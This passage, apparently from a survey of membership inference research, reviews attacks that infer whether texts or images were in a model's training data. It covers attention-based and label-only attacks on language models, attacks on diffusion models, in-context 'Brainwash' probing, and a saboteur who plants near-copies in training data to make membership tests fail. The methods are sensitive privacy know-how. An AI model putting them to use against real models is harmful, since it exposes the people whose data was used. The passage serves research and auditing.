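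Attackers with full access to a model can use more than its token probabilities. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, and each head assigns its own weights to the tokens.

One version of AttenMIA alters the text by dropping some tokens, replacing some with unrelated ones, or putting an unrelated non-member text in front. It records how much each head's attention changes and gives these measurements to a small neural network that the attacker has trained on known members and non-members. Another version leaves the text unchanged and compares the attention in neighbouring layers.

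Zaree and colleagues make opposite claims about whether altering a text changes the model's attention more for members or for non-members. They first argue that altering a member disrupts the attention pattern that the model memorized, so members' attention should change more. When they dropped seven tokens from each text, members' attention did generally change more in OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta. They later write that members' attention tends to be more stable, and support this with measurements on a Pythia model. The experiments used different models, texts and measures of change, so both observations may be correct. The attack's neural network learns from labelled examples whether more or less change indicates membership, so the attack can succeed even if this isn't known in advance.

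On WikiMIA texts of 32 tokens, the version with altered texts had a reported average AUC of 0.988 and found 83.9% of members at an FPR of 1%. The neighbour attack had an AUC of 0.669 and found 0.7%. But a network trained on labelled WikiMIA texts can learn to distinguish old texts from new ones, so these results are weak evidence that it can detect membership.

Zaree and colleagues also tested AttenMIA on MIMIR, the benchmark that Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, and its average AUC was 0.83 to 0.87. But the simpler attacks also did much better than in Duan and colleagues' study. On mathematics texts, for instance, plain loss had an AUC of 0.86 against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, compared with 0.485 in the earlier study. This is probably because Zaree and colleagues used a version of the benchmark that leaves out non-members that overlap heavily with the training data.

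General web pages are a better comparison because the simpler attacks stayed close to guessing there, with AUCs of 0.48 to 0.55, while AttenMIA reached 0.66 to 0.71. If that improvement reflects membership, attention contains information that the probabilities do not. Training the same network on attention from a model that had never seen the Pile could test this, since any success would have to come from differences between the texts.

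The results on OLMo 2, which did not include AttenMIA, are another reason for caution. The best attack that learned from labelled examples had an AUC of 0.68 when trained and tested on the same kind of text, but only 0.61 when tested on a kind it had not trained on.

### Near-copies and the definition of a member

All these attacks use the strict definition of a member, under which changing one word turns a member into a non-member. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" because natural language contains so many near-copies.

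The strict definition may also miss what an auditor cares about. Duan and colleagues give the example of a confidential plan, "Product launch in Q2, 2025". A model trained on this text could reveal the plan through the paraphrase "Q2 2025 release", which is not a member under the strict definition.

Current attacks rarely identify such near-copies. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member with a random one and applied a threshold that 10% of ordinary non-members passed. Only 0.7% of the altered arXiv papers passed under the reference attack, and none did under the plain loss attack. This is partly because a random token is out of place in any text, whether or not the model trained on it, but the effect is still surprisingly large. If the loss on one token in 200 rises by 10, the average loss rises by only 0.05, so the random token must also have disrupted later predictions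 to produce this result.

Some researchers have therefore proposed counting a text as a member if the training data contains anything sufficiently similar. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda et al., 2025) shows that someone who can add texts to the training data can make membership tests fail under this definition too. Unlike the fabricator in the previous section, who altered the example under test, this saboteur plants other texts, for instance by editing web pages that the developer will later collect.

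Suppose two texts count as similar if they share a 7-gram. To make a non-member look like a member, the saboteur takes a text similar to the target and changes tokens until the two no longer share a 7-gram, while keeping the model's internal response to the text much the same. Training on the changed text then lowers the loss on the target. To hide a member, the saboteur replaces the similar text in the training data with one that shares a single 7-gram with the target but otherwise has little in common with it. The target still counts as a member, but the model has learned almost nothing about it.

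Mangaokar and colleagues also proved a trade-off. They define a test's advantage as the difference between its average scores for members and non-members. For any target text,

advantage without planted texts + advantage with planted texts ≤ δ,

where δ measures how imperfectly the planted texts imitate the effect of the real ones. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and a test with an advantage of 0.2 on clean data has an advantage of −0.2 or worse on sabotaged data. A more accurate test is then easier to turn against its user.

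The experiments used a Pythia model fine-tuned on 100,000 Wikipedia passages and 500 texts containing personal details. Another 500 such texts, the non-members, were kept out of the training data. The saboteur planted one text for each member and ten for each non-member. The table shows the AUC of a test that compares a text's loss with the loss on perturbed copies.

| What counts as a member | AUC before | AUC after |
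|---|---|---|
| Shares a 7-gram with a training text | 0.600 | 0.274 |
| Has a similar meaning, as measured by another model | 0.586 | 0.424 |
| Differs from a training text by few edits | 0.590 | 0.447 |
| Matches a training text exactly | 0.570 | 0.059 |

Other tests also failed. Under the 7-gram definition, the AUC of a reference attack fell from 0.647 to 0.089. Mangaokar and colleagues did not run the attack on pretraining, where the tests have a much smaller advantage to reverse.

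Some of these errors come from the definition of membership rather than from the tests. Under the exact-match definition, the saboteur can plant near-copies of a non-member, and the model trains on ten of them but on each true member only once. A test that ranks the non-member higher correctly reflects what the model learned, but the definition counts this as an error. Similarly, one shared 7-gram is a weak reason to call a text a member. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest that a better definition might depend on the model. In a copyright dispute, though, an author who had planted near-copies of their own work could still use a positive result to accuse a developer who had carefully excluded the original.

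## Diffusion models and other image generators

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise. To train one, the developer takes a training picture, picks a noise level at random and mixes in Gaussian noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise.

Here a runs from almost 1 (hardly any noise) to almost 0 (hardly any picture), often across 1,000 levels called timesteps. A network predicts the noise from the noisy picture and the timestep, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step.

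Computing a diffusion model's ordinary loss on a picture requires adding noise to it, so even an attacker who only wants the loss has to perturb the input. With suitable weights, the loss averaged over all noise levels is, up to a constant, an upper bound on −log p, where p is the probability density the model gives the picture. A low loss therefore usually means a high probability, as in a language model.

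### Sharp peaks

The neighbour attack on language models looks for texts that are more probable than altered copies of them. For pictures, the formula for loss curvature in classifiers gives a continuous version of this idea. Under independent noise with a small variance σ², the slope of log p has no effect on average, because the noise is as likely to go uphill as downhill. The average change in log-probability is about

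(σ²/2) × the sum of the second derivatives of log p.

This sum is negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper one. If training has put a sharp peak at a memorized picture, adding noise should lower that picture's log-probability more than an unseen picture's.

The simplest example is a single pixel value with a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation s. The second derivative of log p is then −1/s² everywhere, and the formula is exact for noise of any strength. The table compares a wide and a narrow peak for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last row shows the typical error when the model makes the best possible guess at the original value from the noisy one.

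| | Wide peak, s = 1 | Narrow peak, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second derivative of log p | −1 | −100 |
| Average change in log p | −0.125 | −12.5 |
| Typical error after restoration | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Noise lowers the log-probability 100 times as much on the narrow peak, but the model also restores the value much more accurately there. An attacker would therefore find this example sensitive to noise when measuring probabilities, but robust when looking at restored images. The robustness of the restored images resembles the max-margin argument for classifiers, in which the classifier gives the same answer for a member after a perturbation.

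The two effects have a common cause. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, use a formula that connects them. For one pixel value with added noise of variance σ², it reduces to

variance of the original, given the noisy value = σ² + σ⁴ × second derivative,

where the second derivative is that of the log-density of noisy values. The more negative it is, the less doubt remains about the original. For the narrow peak it is −3.85, so the variance is 0.25 − 0.0625 × 3.85, or about 0.01, which matches the error of 0.10 in the table.

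### Attacks that test restoration

SecMI, which Duan, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Are Diffusion Models Vulnerable to Membership Inference Attacks?*, assumes that a model makes smaller denoising errors on members. With random noise, the error varies from one draw to the next, so an attacker would have to average many draws. SecMI avoids this by using the model's own noise predictions:

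1. Move the picture up to timestep 100 of 1,000 in ten steps, adding the noise that the model predicts.
2. Move the result one step further up and then one step back down.
3. Measure the squared difference between the pictures before and after step 2. A small difference counts as a sign of membership.

Duan, Kong and colleagues trained diffusion models on half of the training images in each of four datasets (25,000 images for CIFAR-10) and used the other half as non-members. SecMI's average AUC was 0.881. It identified 9.1% to 12.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, and less than 1% at an FPR of 0.1%. A version that feeds the errors for all the pixels to a neural network had an average AUC of 0.949, but the attacker had to train that network on a fifth of the target's true members and non-members.

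SecMI worked well between timesteps 50 and 150, and the difference between members and non-members shrank as the noise grew. At the highest noise levels, almost nothing of the picture remains, so the model has little image information to use.

SecMI needs the model's intermediate results, which commercial services rarely provide. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (2024) tests restoration using a service that returns variations of a picture. The attacker requests several variations, averages them to remove some of their randomness, and labels the picture a member if the average is close to the original. *Model Will Tell* (2024) instead degrades the face in a photograph, has the model restore it, and compares the result with the original.

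### An attack that measures the drop in probability

In *A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) look directly for peaks in the model's probability distribution. Their attack, PFAMI, estimates a picture's relative probability from its denoising errors at ten timesteps, repeats the estimate for a slightly altered copy, and treats a large relative drop as a sign of membership. On the models they tested, altering members tended to lower their probability, while the change for non-members stayed around zero.

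They trained one model on 50,000 photographs of celebrities' faces and another on 30,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Besides diffusion models, they attacked variational autoencoders (VAEs), an older kind of generator that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. The table gives AUCs. SecMI does not apply to VAEs, so the comparison for VAEs is with the best of the earlier attacks, which had full access to the model.

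| Target | Best version of an earlier attack | PFAMI, one altered copy | PFAMI, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, faces | 0.867 (SecMI) | 0.965 | 0.986 |
| Diffusion model, Tiny ImageNet | 0.859 (SecMI) | 0.961 | 0.978 |
| VAE, faces | 0.691 | 0.900 | 0.939 |
| VAE, Tiny ImageNet | 0.690 | 0.893 | 0.927 |

The altered copies account for much, but not all, of PFAMI's result, because PFAMI also adjusts its probability estimates with a reference model trained on separate pictures. Without the altered copies, the neural-network version's AUC on the face diffusion model fell from 0.986 to 0.781.

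Fu and colleagues interpret the drop as an estimate of the second derivative, but the slope may also contribute because their default alteration is a crop. With random noise, equal and opposite changes cancel the effect of the slope, whereas a crop has no opposite. The attack's success also depends heavily on the alteration. On the face diffusion model, the single-copy attack found 57.4% of members at an FPR of 1% when it rotated the pictures, 46.8% when it cropped them, 29.1% when it changed their brightness and 4.4% when it changed their colour saturation. A picture can therefore look like a peak in one direction but not in another.

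Fu and colleagues argue that their attack detects memorization even in models that have not overfit, because they stopped training before the loss on unseen pictures began to rise. But they trained the face model for about 300 epochs, so it still processed every member hundreds of times.

### Large models trained on broad data

Developers train large image generators on millions or billions of pictures and may use each one only once. In *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, Liang and You (2024) tested SecMI and PFAMI on three such models and reproduced two older tests. One of the older tests used a model trained for 500 passes over its data, and both took non-members from a different collection than the members. LAION is a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and COCO is a much smaller collection of everyday photographs.

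| Model | Members / non-members | Passes | SecMI, AUC | PFAMI, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | CelebA faces / FFHQ faces | 500 | 0.613 | 0.917 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION / COCO | 1 | 0.699 | 0.587 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION / LAION | 1 | 0.523 | 0.510 |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog / COCO | 1 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Kohaku-XL | HakuBooru comics / HakuBooru comics | 1 | 0.501 | 0.498 |

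Both attacks did little or no better than guessing on the last three tests. The second and third rows use the same model, so SecMI's AUC of 0.699 came mostly from differences between LAION and COCO pictures. Duan, Kong and colleagues had also used that pairing and taken their AUC of about 0.70 as evidence that SecMI works on large models. A classifier that Liang and You trained on the pictures alone, without using Stable Diffusion, identified 90% of the members in that pairing at an FPR of 11.6%.

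Liang and You give two reasons for the failure. Training for one step per picture lowers the loss on that picture only slightly. The loss also depends on the random noise, whose effect may be larger than the difference in loss between members and non-members.

Attacks that use more than the loss may still detect members. Liang and You also tried an existing attack that trains a classifier on the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. When members and non-members both came from LAION, it found 70.2% of members at an FPR of 27.0%, clearly better than the classifier given only the pictures (45.9% at 39.4%). On the comics, it was hardly better than that classifier. The attack also requires the model's parameters and thousands of known members. LiRA is another option, but *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the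 computation needed for its shadow models as prohibitive.

Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion add noise to a compressed representation of a picture, which a decoder turns back into a picture. How easily membership can be detected also depends on where the picture lies in the space of these representations. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (2025) grouped pictures from four datasets by how strongly the decoder distorts the space around them. Membership was consistently easier to detect where the distortion was greater, so a single AUC can hide large differences in risk between pictures.

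### Loss curvature during training

The models that do memorize show how a peak develops. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (October 2026), Sule, Yu and colleagues measured input loss curvature while training diffusion models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet pictures and on 128 or 10,240 faces. They defined curvature as the sum of all the squared second derivatives of the denoising loss with respect to the picture. To measure memorization directly, they generated 10,000 pictures from a model and counted one as a copy if it was much closer to its nearest training picture than to the second nearest.

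Average curvature over the training set rose with the share of copies, but it began rising before copies became common, so the rise alone does not show when memorization starts. The curvature around validation pictures was a better sign. For faces, it followed the training curvature at first, then separated from it when copying began to accelerate, which was after about 100,000 training steps for the model trained on 10,240 faces.

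On ImageNet, average validation curvature fell and then rose as memorization became heavy, while training curvature rose throughout. Validation loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only that loss would have missed the memorization. In the classifiers described earlier, by contrast, curvature eventually fell around training images but kept rising around unseen ones. A likely reason is that a classifier's loss flattens out at very high confidence, whereas a memorizing diffusion model learns to return to one exact image.

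Sule and colleagues suggest stopping training when the relative difference between the two averages,

|training curvature − validation curvature| / training curvature,

passes a chosen limit. The developer would not have to generate any pictures to calculate it. They also considered stopping when this difference reaches its peak, but by then most of the ImageNet models were already memorizing heavily.

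The averages do not carry over to individual pictures. When copying began, copied training pictures did have higher curvature than the others. But once the face model was reproducing every training picture, a picture's curvature did not predict how often it appeared among the generated ones. (This count concerns the model's output, not duplicates in the training data.)

For single pictures, Sule and colleagues propose comparing a model trained with the picture to one trained without it, as LiRA does. They prove an upper bound on the resulting change in loss. When the model overfits, the main part of the bound that depends on the picture is

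(3/2) × curvature × (distance to the nearest other training picture)²,

where the curvature comes from the model trained without the picture. Isolated pictures can therefore have the most to gain from membership, much as isolated support vectors do in a max-margin classifier. But the bound also contains a constant that may grow with the size of the training set, and Sule and colleagues call it a plausibility argument. They tested it by removing the ten most memorized pictures from two ImageNet training sets and retraining. The curvature around those pictures roughly followed the change in loss until very late in training, when the relationship broke down.

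### Returning to the same picture

Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found signs of memorization while the model was still generating almost no copies. They estimated the sum of the second derivatives of log p around training and unseen pictures, and the sum became more negative around the training pictures.

They then used restoration to expose the peaks. In each cycle, they added some noise to a picture, had the model remove it, and used the result to start the next cycle. At one stage of training on faces, copies made up 0.1% of ordinary generated pictures, but more than 30% of pictures after 500 cycles. Ordinary generation starts from pure noise and rarely lands near one of these peaks, but repeated small changes can move a picture to a peak and keep it there.

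For an idealized model that has memorized its training data perfectly, Verma and colleagues prove that a cycle starting at a training picture fails to return to it with probability at most

½ × the sum of e^(−d²/(8q)) over all other training pictures,

where d is the distance to the other picture and q is the variance of the noise. With a single other picture at a distance of four standard deviations of the noise, the limit is 6.8%. At ten standard deviations, it is about two in a million. Weak noise and isolation therefore make accurate restoration more likely.

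However, returning to the same picture does not prove membership. Early in training, many cycles settled on stable pictures that matched no single training picture, though these became rarer as training continued. A restoration attack could wrongly label such a picture a member, just as a distance attack on a classifier wrongly labels an easy non-member.

### Sharpness and memorized prompts

Some prompts make a text-to-image model reproduce a training picture. Jeon, Kim and No (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Generative Models via Sharpness of Probability Landscapes*, detect these prompts by how sharply they concentrate the model's probabilities. A Stable Diffusion picture has 16,384 values in compressed form, too many to calculate all the second derivatives of log p. The gradient of log p, which the model's noise predictions already provide, can be used instead. For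 a Gaussian distribution, the average squared length of this gradient equals the negative of the sum of the second derivatives. In the one-dimensional example, it is 1 for the wide peak and 100 for the narrow one.

Wen and colleagues' earlier detection method measures how much the gradient changes when the model receives the prompt. Jeon and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring how much the prompt sharpens the distribution. They amplify the signal by multiplying the change in gradient by the change in second derivatives. They tested their method on 500 memorized and 500 ordinary prompts for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Using one denoising step from each of four random starting points, the method had an AUC of 0.998 and found 98.2% of the memorized prompts at an FPR of 1%. On version 2.0, the AUC was 0.991.

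These figures are not comparable with PFAMI's AUC of about 0.51 on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Jeon and colleagues separated prompts already known to reproduce training pictures from prompts that do not, whereas Liang and You tested ordinary members, most of which the model probably cannot reproduce. Sharpness is very good at detecting pictures the model can reproduce, but a picture without a sharp peak may still have been in the training data.

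Adding up sharpness over all directions can also hide memorization. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) shows that the length of the gradient is a reliable measure only when the distribution is about equally wide in every direction. At low noise levels the widths often differ, and a large value in one direction can be offset by a small one in another. In those conditions, the values of Wen and colleagues' measure for memorized and ordinary cases overlapped much more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, was 0.022, compared with 0.166 when the widths were similar.

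Sharpness can also arise without memorization. Kim and Lee give the example of a prompt that asks for a black background. The background pixels hardly vary between generated images, so the curvature there is high even though the model is only following the prompt. Simple content therefore looks memorized, which is again the problem of example difficulty.

Their remedy is to subtract the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely, either the same model without the prompt or a version of it with less training. On Stable Diffusion, the subtraction removed most of the false signal from plain backgrounds and located the copied parts of pictures more accurately than an earlier method based on the model's attention. The same approach can therefore reveal a copied region even when the rest of the picture is new.

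## Language models that return only text

Commercial language models often return text without probabilities. An attacker using one is in much the same position as the label-only attackers of 2020, who counted how many noisy copies of a picture kept their label. The attacker can edit a prompt and see whether the output changes. But two generated texts can differ in wording, meaning or both, so the attacker has to measure how similar they are rather than just check whether a label changed.

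### Comparing texts instead of labels

A common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the texts have m and n words and share a series of c words, one version of the score is 2c/(m + n). Suppose a model summarizes a conversation as "The meeting moved to Friday". The table compares this summary with two that the model might produce after the conversation is edited.

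| Summary after the edit | Shared series | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| They postponed the meeting until Friday | the, meeting, Friday | 0.55 |
| The meeting moved to Monday | the, meeting, moved, to | 0.80 |

The summary with the wrong day scores higher than the correct paraphrase. Attackers therefore often also use an embedding model, which converts each text to a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This works better for paraphrases, but "Friday" and "Monday" may still get similar lists.

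Randomness adds more noise, because many services pick each word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If repeated answers to the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.70, and answers to the original and edited prompts have an average similarity of 0.66, the edit lowers the average by only 0.04. Always choosing the most probable word removes the randomness, but then a slight shift in probability can change an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer.

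Training can make a model's output text less likely to change when the prompt is edited, even while it makes the probabilities more sensitive to edits. Suppose a model always outputs the more probable of two words. The table shows the probability of the word it chooses for the original prompt.

| Text and edit | Before the edit | After the edit | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-member, small edit | 0.52 | 0.47 | Yes |
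| Member, small edit | 0.90 | 0.75 | No |
| Member, edit that removes the cue | 0.90 | 0.20 | Yes |

The small edit lowers the word's probability three times as much for the member as for the non-member, but the member's output stays the same because its word started with a larger lead over the alternatives. This is the max-margin argument applied to a single word. The argument fails if the model learned to produce the word only after an exact wording that the edit removes.

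### Summaries that survive edits

In *Assessing Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Tang, Lueck and colleagues (2023) applied the max-margin argument to models that summarize documents. They expected that editing a document would change its summary less if the document was in the training data. Their main target was BART, a language model that they fine-tuned on pairs of documents and human-written summaries.

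The attacker edited each document by replacing 10% of the words with synonyms, swapping sentences, or translating the text into another language and back. The attacker trained one shadow model on similar data, then trained a classifier to recognize that model's training documents from similarity scores.

Their simplest attack compares the model's summary of the unedited document with the reference summary, since training makes the two more alike. A stronger version also compares the reference with the summaries of the edited documents. The document-only attack has no reference summary, so it compares the summaries of the edited documents with the summary of the original. The table gives the results for sentence swapping with six edited copies and a small neural network as the classifier. Each cell shows the AUC, then the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

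| Dataset | Training pairs | Reference summary, no edits | Reference summary, with edits | Document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat conversations | 13,369 | 0.658 / 2.15% | 0.670 / 2.49% | 0.571 / 1.97% |
| News articles | 252,085 | 0.558 / 1.17% | 0.563 / 1.36% | 0.531 / 1.07% |
| Radiology reports | 78,544 | 0.707 / 3.05% | 0.713 / 3.57% | 0.602 / 2.67% |

Members' summaries varied less when the input was edited, as Tang and colleagues expected. But when the attacker had the reference summary, the edits raised the AUC by only 0.004 to 0.012. Most of the evidence came from how closely the unedited output matched the reference. Similarly, the gap attack accounted for a large share of the distance attacks' success on image classifiers.

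The document-only attack is the purest test of robustness here, and it is weak on average. At the strict threshold, it still identified about 267 of 10,000 members among the radiology reports and wrongly flagged ten non-members. If one candidate in ten were a member, about 75% of the candidates it flagged would be members.

Some of that success may come from differences in how hard documents are to summarize. A short conversation about one subject has an obvious summary, so the model's output is likely to stay much the same when the conversation is edited, whether or not the model trained on it. A classifier trained with one shadow model can learn what members look like in general, but not how a particular document would behave as a non-member. Tang and colleagues found that the members they detected at the strict threshold had shorter reference summaries than average, although they measured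 this for the attack without edits.

Overfitting also made the attack stronger. The AUC of the attack without edits rose with each further pass over the training data and fell as the training set grew. On the chat conversations, the summaries were best after five passes, when the attack already worked well. Stopping after three would have made the attack much weaker and the summaries only slightly worse, but a developer would have had to run the attack to know when to stop.

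### Why edits reveal little about pretraining data

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, adapted the same idea to pretraining data. They gave the model the opening of a text and three edited versions of it, and compared the model's continuations with the real one. Against Pythia-6.9B on the WikiMIA test set, the attack's AUC was 0.49 to 0.51, depending on the type of edit.

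They give two explanations. The first is that after so few passes over each text, members and non-members differ very little in robustness. The second is that edits to whole words are too coarse to measure such a small difference, because changing even one token can change the next word the model produces for members and non-members alike. Much smaller changes could be made to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but a text-only attacker can't access those numbers.

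A third explanation is that the attack compared long continuations. Once a model's output departs from the original text, the model predicts each later word from its own output instead of the original. He and colleagues found that even without edits, such continuations did not differ notably between members and non-members. They also averaged the continuations' similarity to the real text and did not measure how much each edit changed the output. A continuation that stayed the same across edits but differed from the real text therefore counted as evidence against membership, so the result is not a clean test of the max-margin argument.

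Their own attack, PETAL, makes no edits and generates only one token at a time:

1. Give the target model the first token of the text, then the first two, and so on. Each time, record the one token it generates.
2. Measure the similarity in meaning between each generated token and the real one. If the text has "love" and the model generates "like", the real word was probably more likely than if it had generated "hate".
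3. Run the same procedure on an open model, the surrogate, whose probabilities are visible. Fit a straight line that predicts the log-probability of the real token from the similarity.
4. Use this line to estimate the target's log-probabilities, and treat a high average as a sign of membership.

The table compares AUCs. The last two models are ones that other developers had fine-tuned and published.

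| Target and texts | Edits, best of three | PETAL | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, WikiMIA | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-6.9B, web pages | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-6.9B, GitHub code | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned on medical conversations | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OPT-350M, fine-tuned on history texts | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

PETAL nearly matched the loss attack throughout, so hiding the probabilities did little to conceal which texts were in the training set. Testing a 128-token text on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost about $0.003.

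Weak memorization can't be the only reason edits fail, because on the OPT model the loss separated members from non-members fairly well while the edits did no better than guessing. GitHub code was the one pretraining source where edits worked. He and colleagues suggest that models are especially uncertain about code they have not trained on. Differences between the member and non-member files may also have contributed, as they did in earlier tests on GitHub.

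PETAL's score also depends on how probable the surrogate finds the text. In the published algorithm, the attacker fits a separate line for each text. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its data, so the estimated average log-probability equals

S + k × (T − U),

where S is the surrogate's own average log-probability, k is the slope of the line, and T and U are the average similarities on the target and the surrogate. Suppose that k is 4. A text with S = −3.0, T = 0.50 and U = 0.45 scores −2.8. A text with S = −2.5 and both similarities at 0.50 scores −2.5, so PETAL rates it the likelier member, even though only the first text drew closer answers from the target than from the surrogate.

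PETAL therefore doesn't correct for how difficult a text is, and part of its AUC could come from a surrogate that never trained on the texts. This matters most on test sets split by date, such as WikiMIA. He et al. also reported AUCs of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but those test sets were split by date too.

### Putting unrelated text in front

*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) treats sensitivity as the sign of membership. Its attack, SimMIA, also predicts one word at a time, but it samples up to 100 candidates for each word and averages their similarity to the real word. It then repeats the process with several non-member texts in front and divides the second similarity by the first. As in ReCaLL, the unrelated text should disrupt members more than non-members, so a low ratio counts as evidence of membership.

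On 32-word WikiMIA texts, SimMIA had an AUC of 0.701 against Pythia-6.9B. Without the comparison, the AUC fell to 0.574. When Yi and Li kept the comparison but generated long continuations instead of single words, the AUC was 0.558 for 32-word texts, 0.501 for 64-word texts and 0.477 for 128-word texts. These results support the idea that long continuations were much of the reason edits failed in the experiments on pretraining data.

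However, the direction of the effect may have little to do with membership. In WikiMIA, the non-member texts placed in front come from the same recent period as the non-members being tested. They may help the model predict other recent texts, which would raise the non-members' ratios even if the model had memorized nothing. Consistent with this, the AUC was 0.777 when the texts placed in front resembled the text being tested and 0.583 when they differed most from it. ReCaLL did no better than guessing overall in the matched test on OLMo 2.

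Yi and Li also tested commercial models, using Wikipedia text about events from 2015–2016 as members and text about events from March to September 2025 as non-members. SimMIA had AUCs of 0.867 on Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.757 on GPT-5-Chat and 0.754 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap of nearly a decade between the two sets makes it hard to interpret these results as membership inference. SimMIA's AUC on Pythia-6.9B was 0.571 for general web pages, where members and non-members came from the same source.

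### Examples placed in the prompt

In-context learning adapts a model to a task by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. If a hospital includes patients' records as hidden examples, an attacker can use a membership attack to try to determine whose records they are. A member here is an example in the prompt. Because a prompt usually contains only a few examples, each can have a large influence.

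Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* that boundary distance is difficult to use with models that return only text, because the attacker can't see the model's parameters or change words gradually. The gap attack also works poorly, because a model such as GPT-3.5 answers many questions correctly without examples in the prompt.

In one alternative, the attacker gives the model the first three words of an example, asks for the rest, and measures how closely the result matches the original. Another, called Brainwash, works even if the service allows only fixed answers such as "positive" and "negative". The attacker repeatedly shows the model the example with a wrong answer and counts the repetitions needed before the model gives that answer. Members should need more repetitions because the hidden prompt already contains the right answer.

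Brainwash counts contradictory examples instead of measuring distance in the input. Only the evidence around the input changes, so the attacker doesn't have to decide which edits preserve the input's meaning. Against LLaMA, Brainwash had an accuracy advantage of more than 95% on two datasets, on a scale where guessing scores zero. Against GPT-3.5, an attack by Wen and colleagues had an advantage of more than 60% on a dataset of questions.

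*TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) compared Brainwash with a robustness attack on TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the label of a new row. TabPFN returns labels instead of text, and the attacker can add small amounts of noise to numbers, so conditions are much closer to those of the original label-only attacks. The robustness attack measures the share of noisy copies of a row that keep the original prediction. Wahdany and colleagues expected predictions for members to be more stable because their labels are in the prompt.

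All four attacks in the table compare each row's result with results from 128 simulated prompts, half of which contain the row. This corrects for difficulty the way LiRA does. The figures are averages over five datasets.

| Attack | What the attacker can do | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | See labels | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| LiRA | See probabilities | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Brainwash | See labels, add examples | 0.81 | 29.7% |
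| LiRA with wrong examples | See probabilities, add examples | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The robustness attack worked in the expected direction but was only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs from 0.509 to 0.635 across the datasets. On the German credit data, changing the strength of the noise or the number of copies kept the AUC between about 0.52 and 0.55, so poor settings probably don't explain the result. Many non-members presumably also keep their labels under noise, whereas Brainwash measures how strongly the prompt supports the correct answer for that exact row.

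Brainwash also worked on language models given the same credit data as text, with AUCs of 0.74 for Gemini and 0.73 for OLMo, compared with 0.88 for TabPFN. But the attacker must be able to add examples to the prompt, which many services may not allow.

### Recall that depends on exact wording

An edited document needs much the same summary as the original, so what the summarization models learned about the original can still apply. Verbatim recall is less robust because changing or moving the text before a passage can remove the cue that prompts the model to reproduce it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls a passage discoverably memorized if a model reproduces it exactly when given the training text that came before it.

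In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) measured how much the position of the cue matters. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages and public-domain books, and set how many times each 8,192-token book passage appeared in training, from 1 to 128.

Given the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced the next 8,000 exactly for 248 of the 500 passages that had appeared 128 times in training. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started slightly later in the passage, even though the prompt was still entirely training text. Longer prompts improved recall, but never fully to the level reached with prompts from the start of the passage. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the earliest tokens to retrieve a passage.

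An attack that removes the first sentence could therefore change a memorized continuation completely. A non-member's continuation was never close to the original text, so removing the sentence reduces its similarity less. For such passages, a drop in similarity to the original is a better sign of membership than a stable output. However, none of these models reproduced even 50 tokens exactly from passages that appeared fewer than eight times in training. Most pretraining texts probably appear too rarely for an attacker to see this effect in the output.

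The training method also affects how fragile recall is. Apertus, a family of open language models, was trained with Goldfish loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the training loss to prevent long verbatim recall. *Apertus* (2025) reports no verbatim memorization of test passages that appeared up to 128 times. Among the most memorized 5% of sequences, the remaining recall did not drop sharply when the prompt started later.

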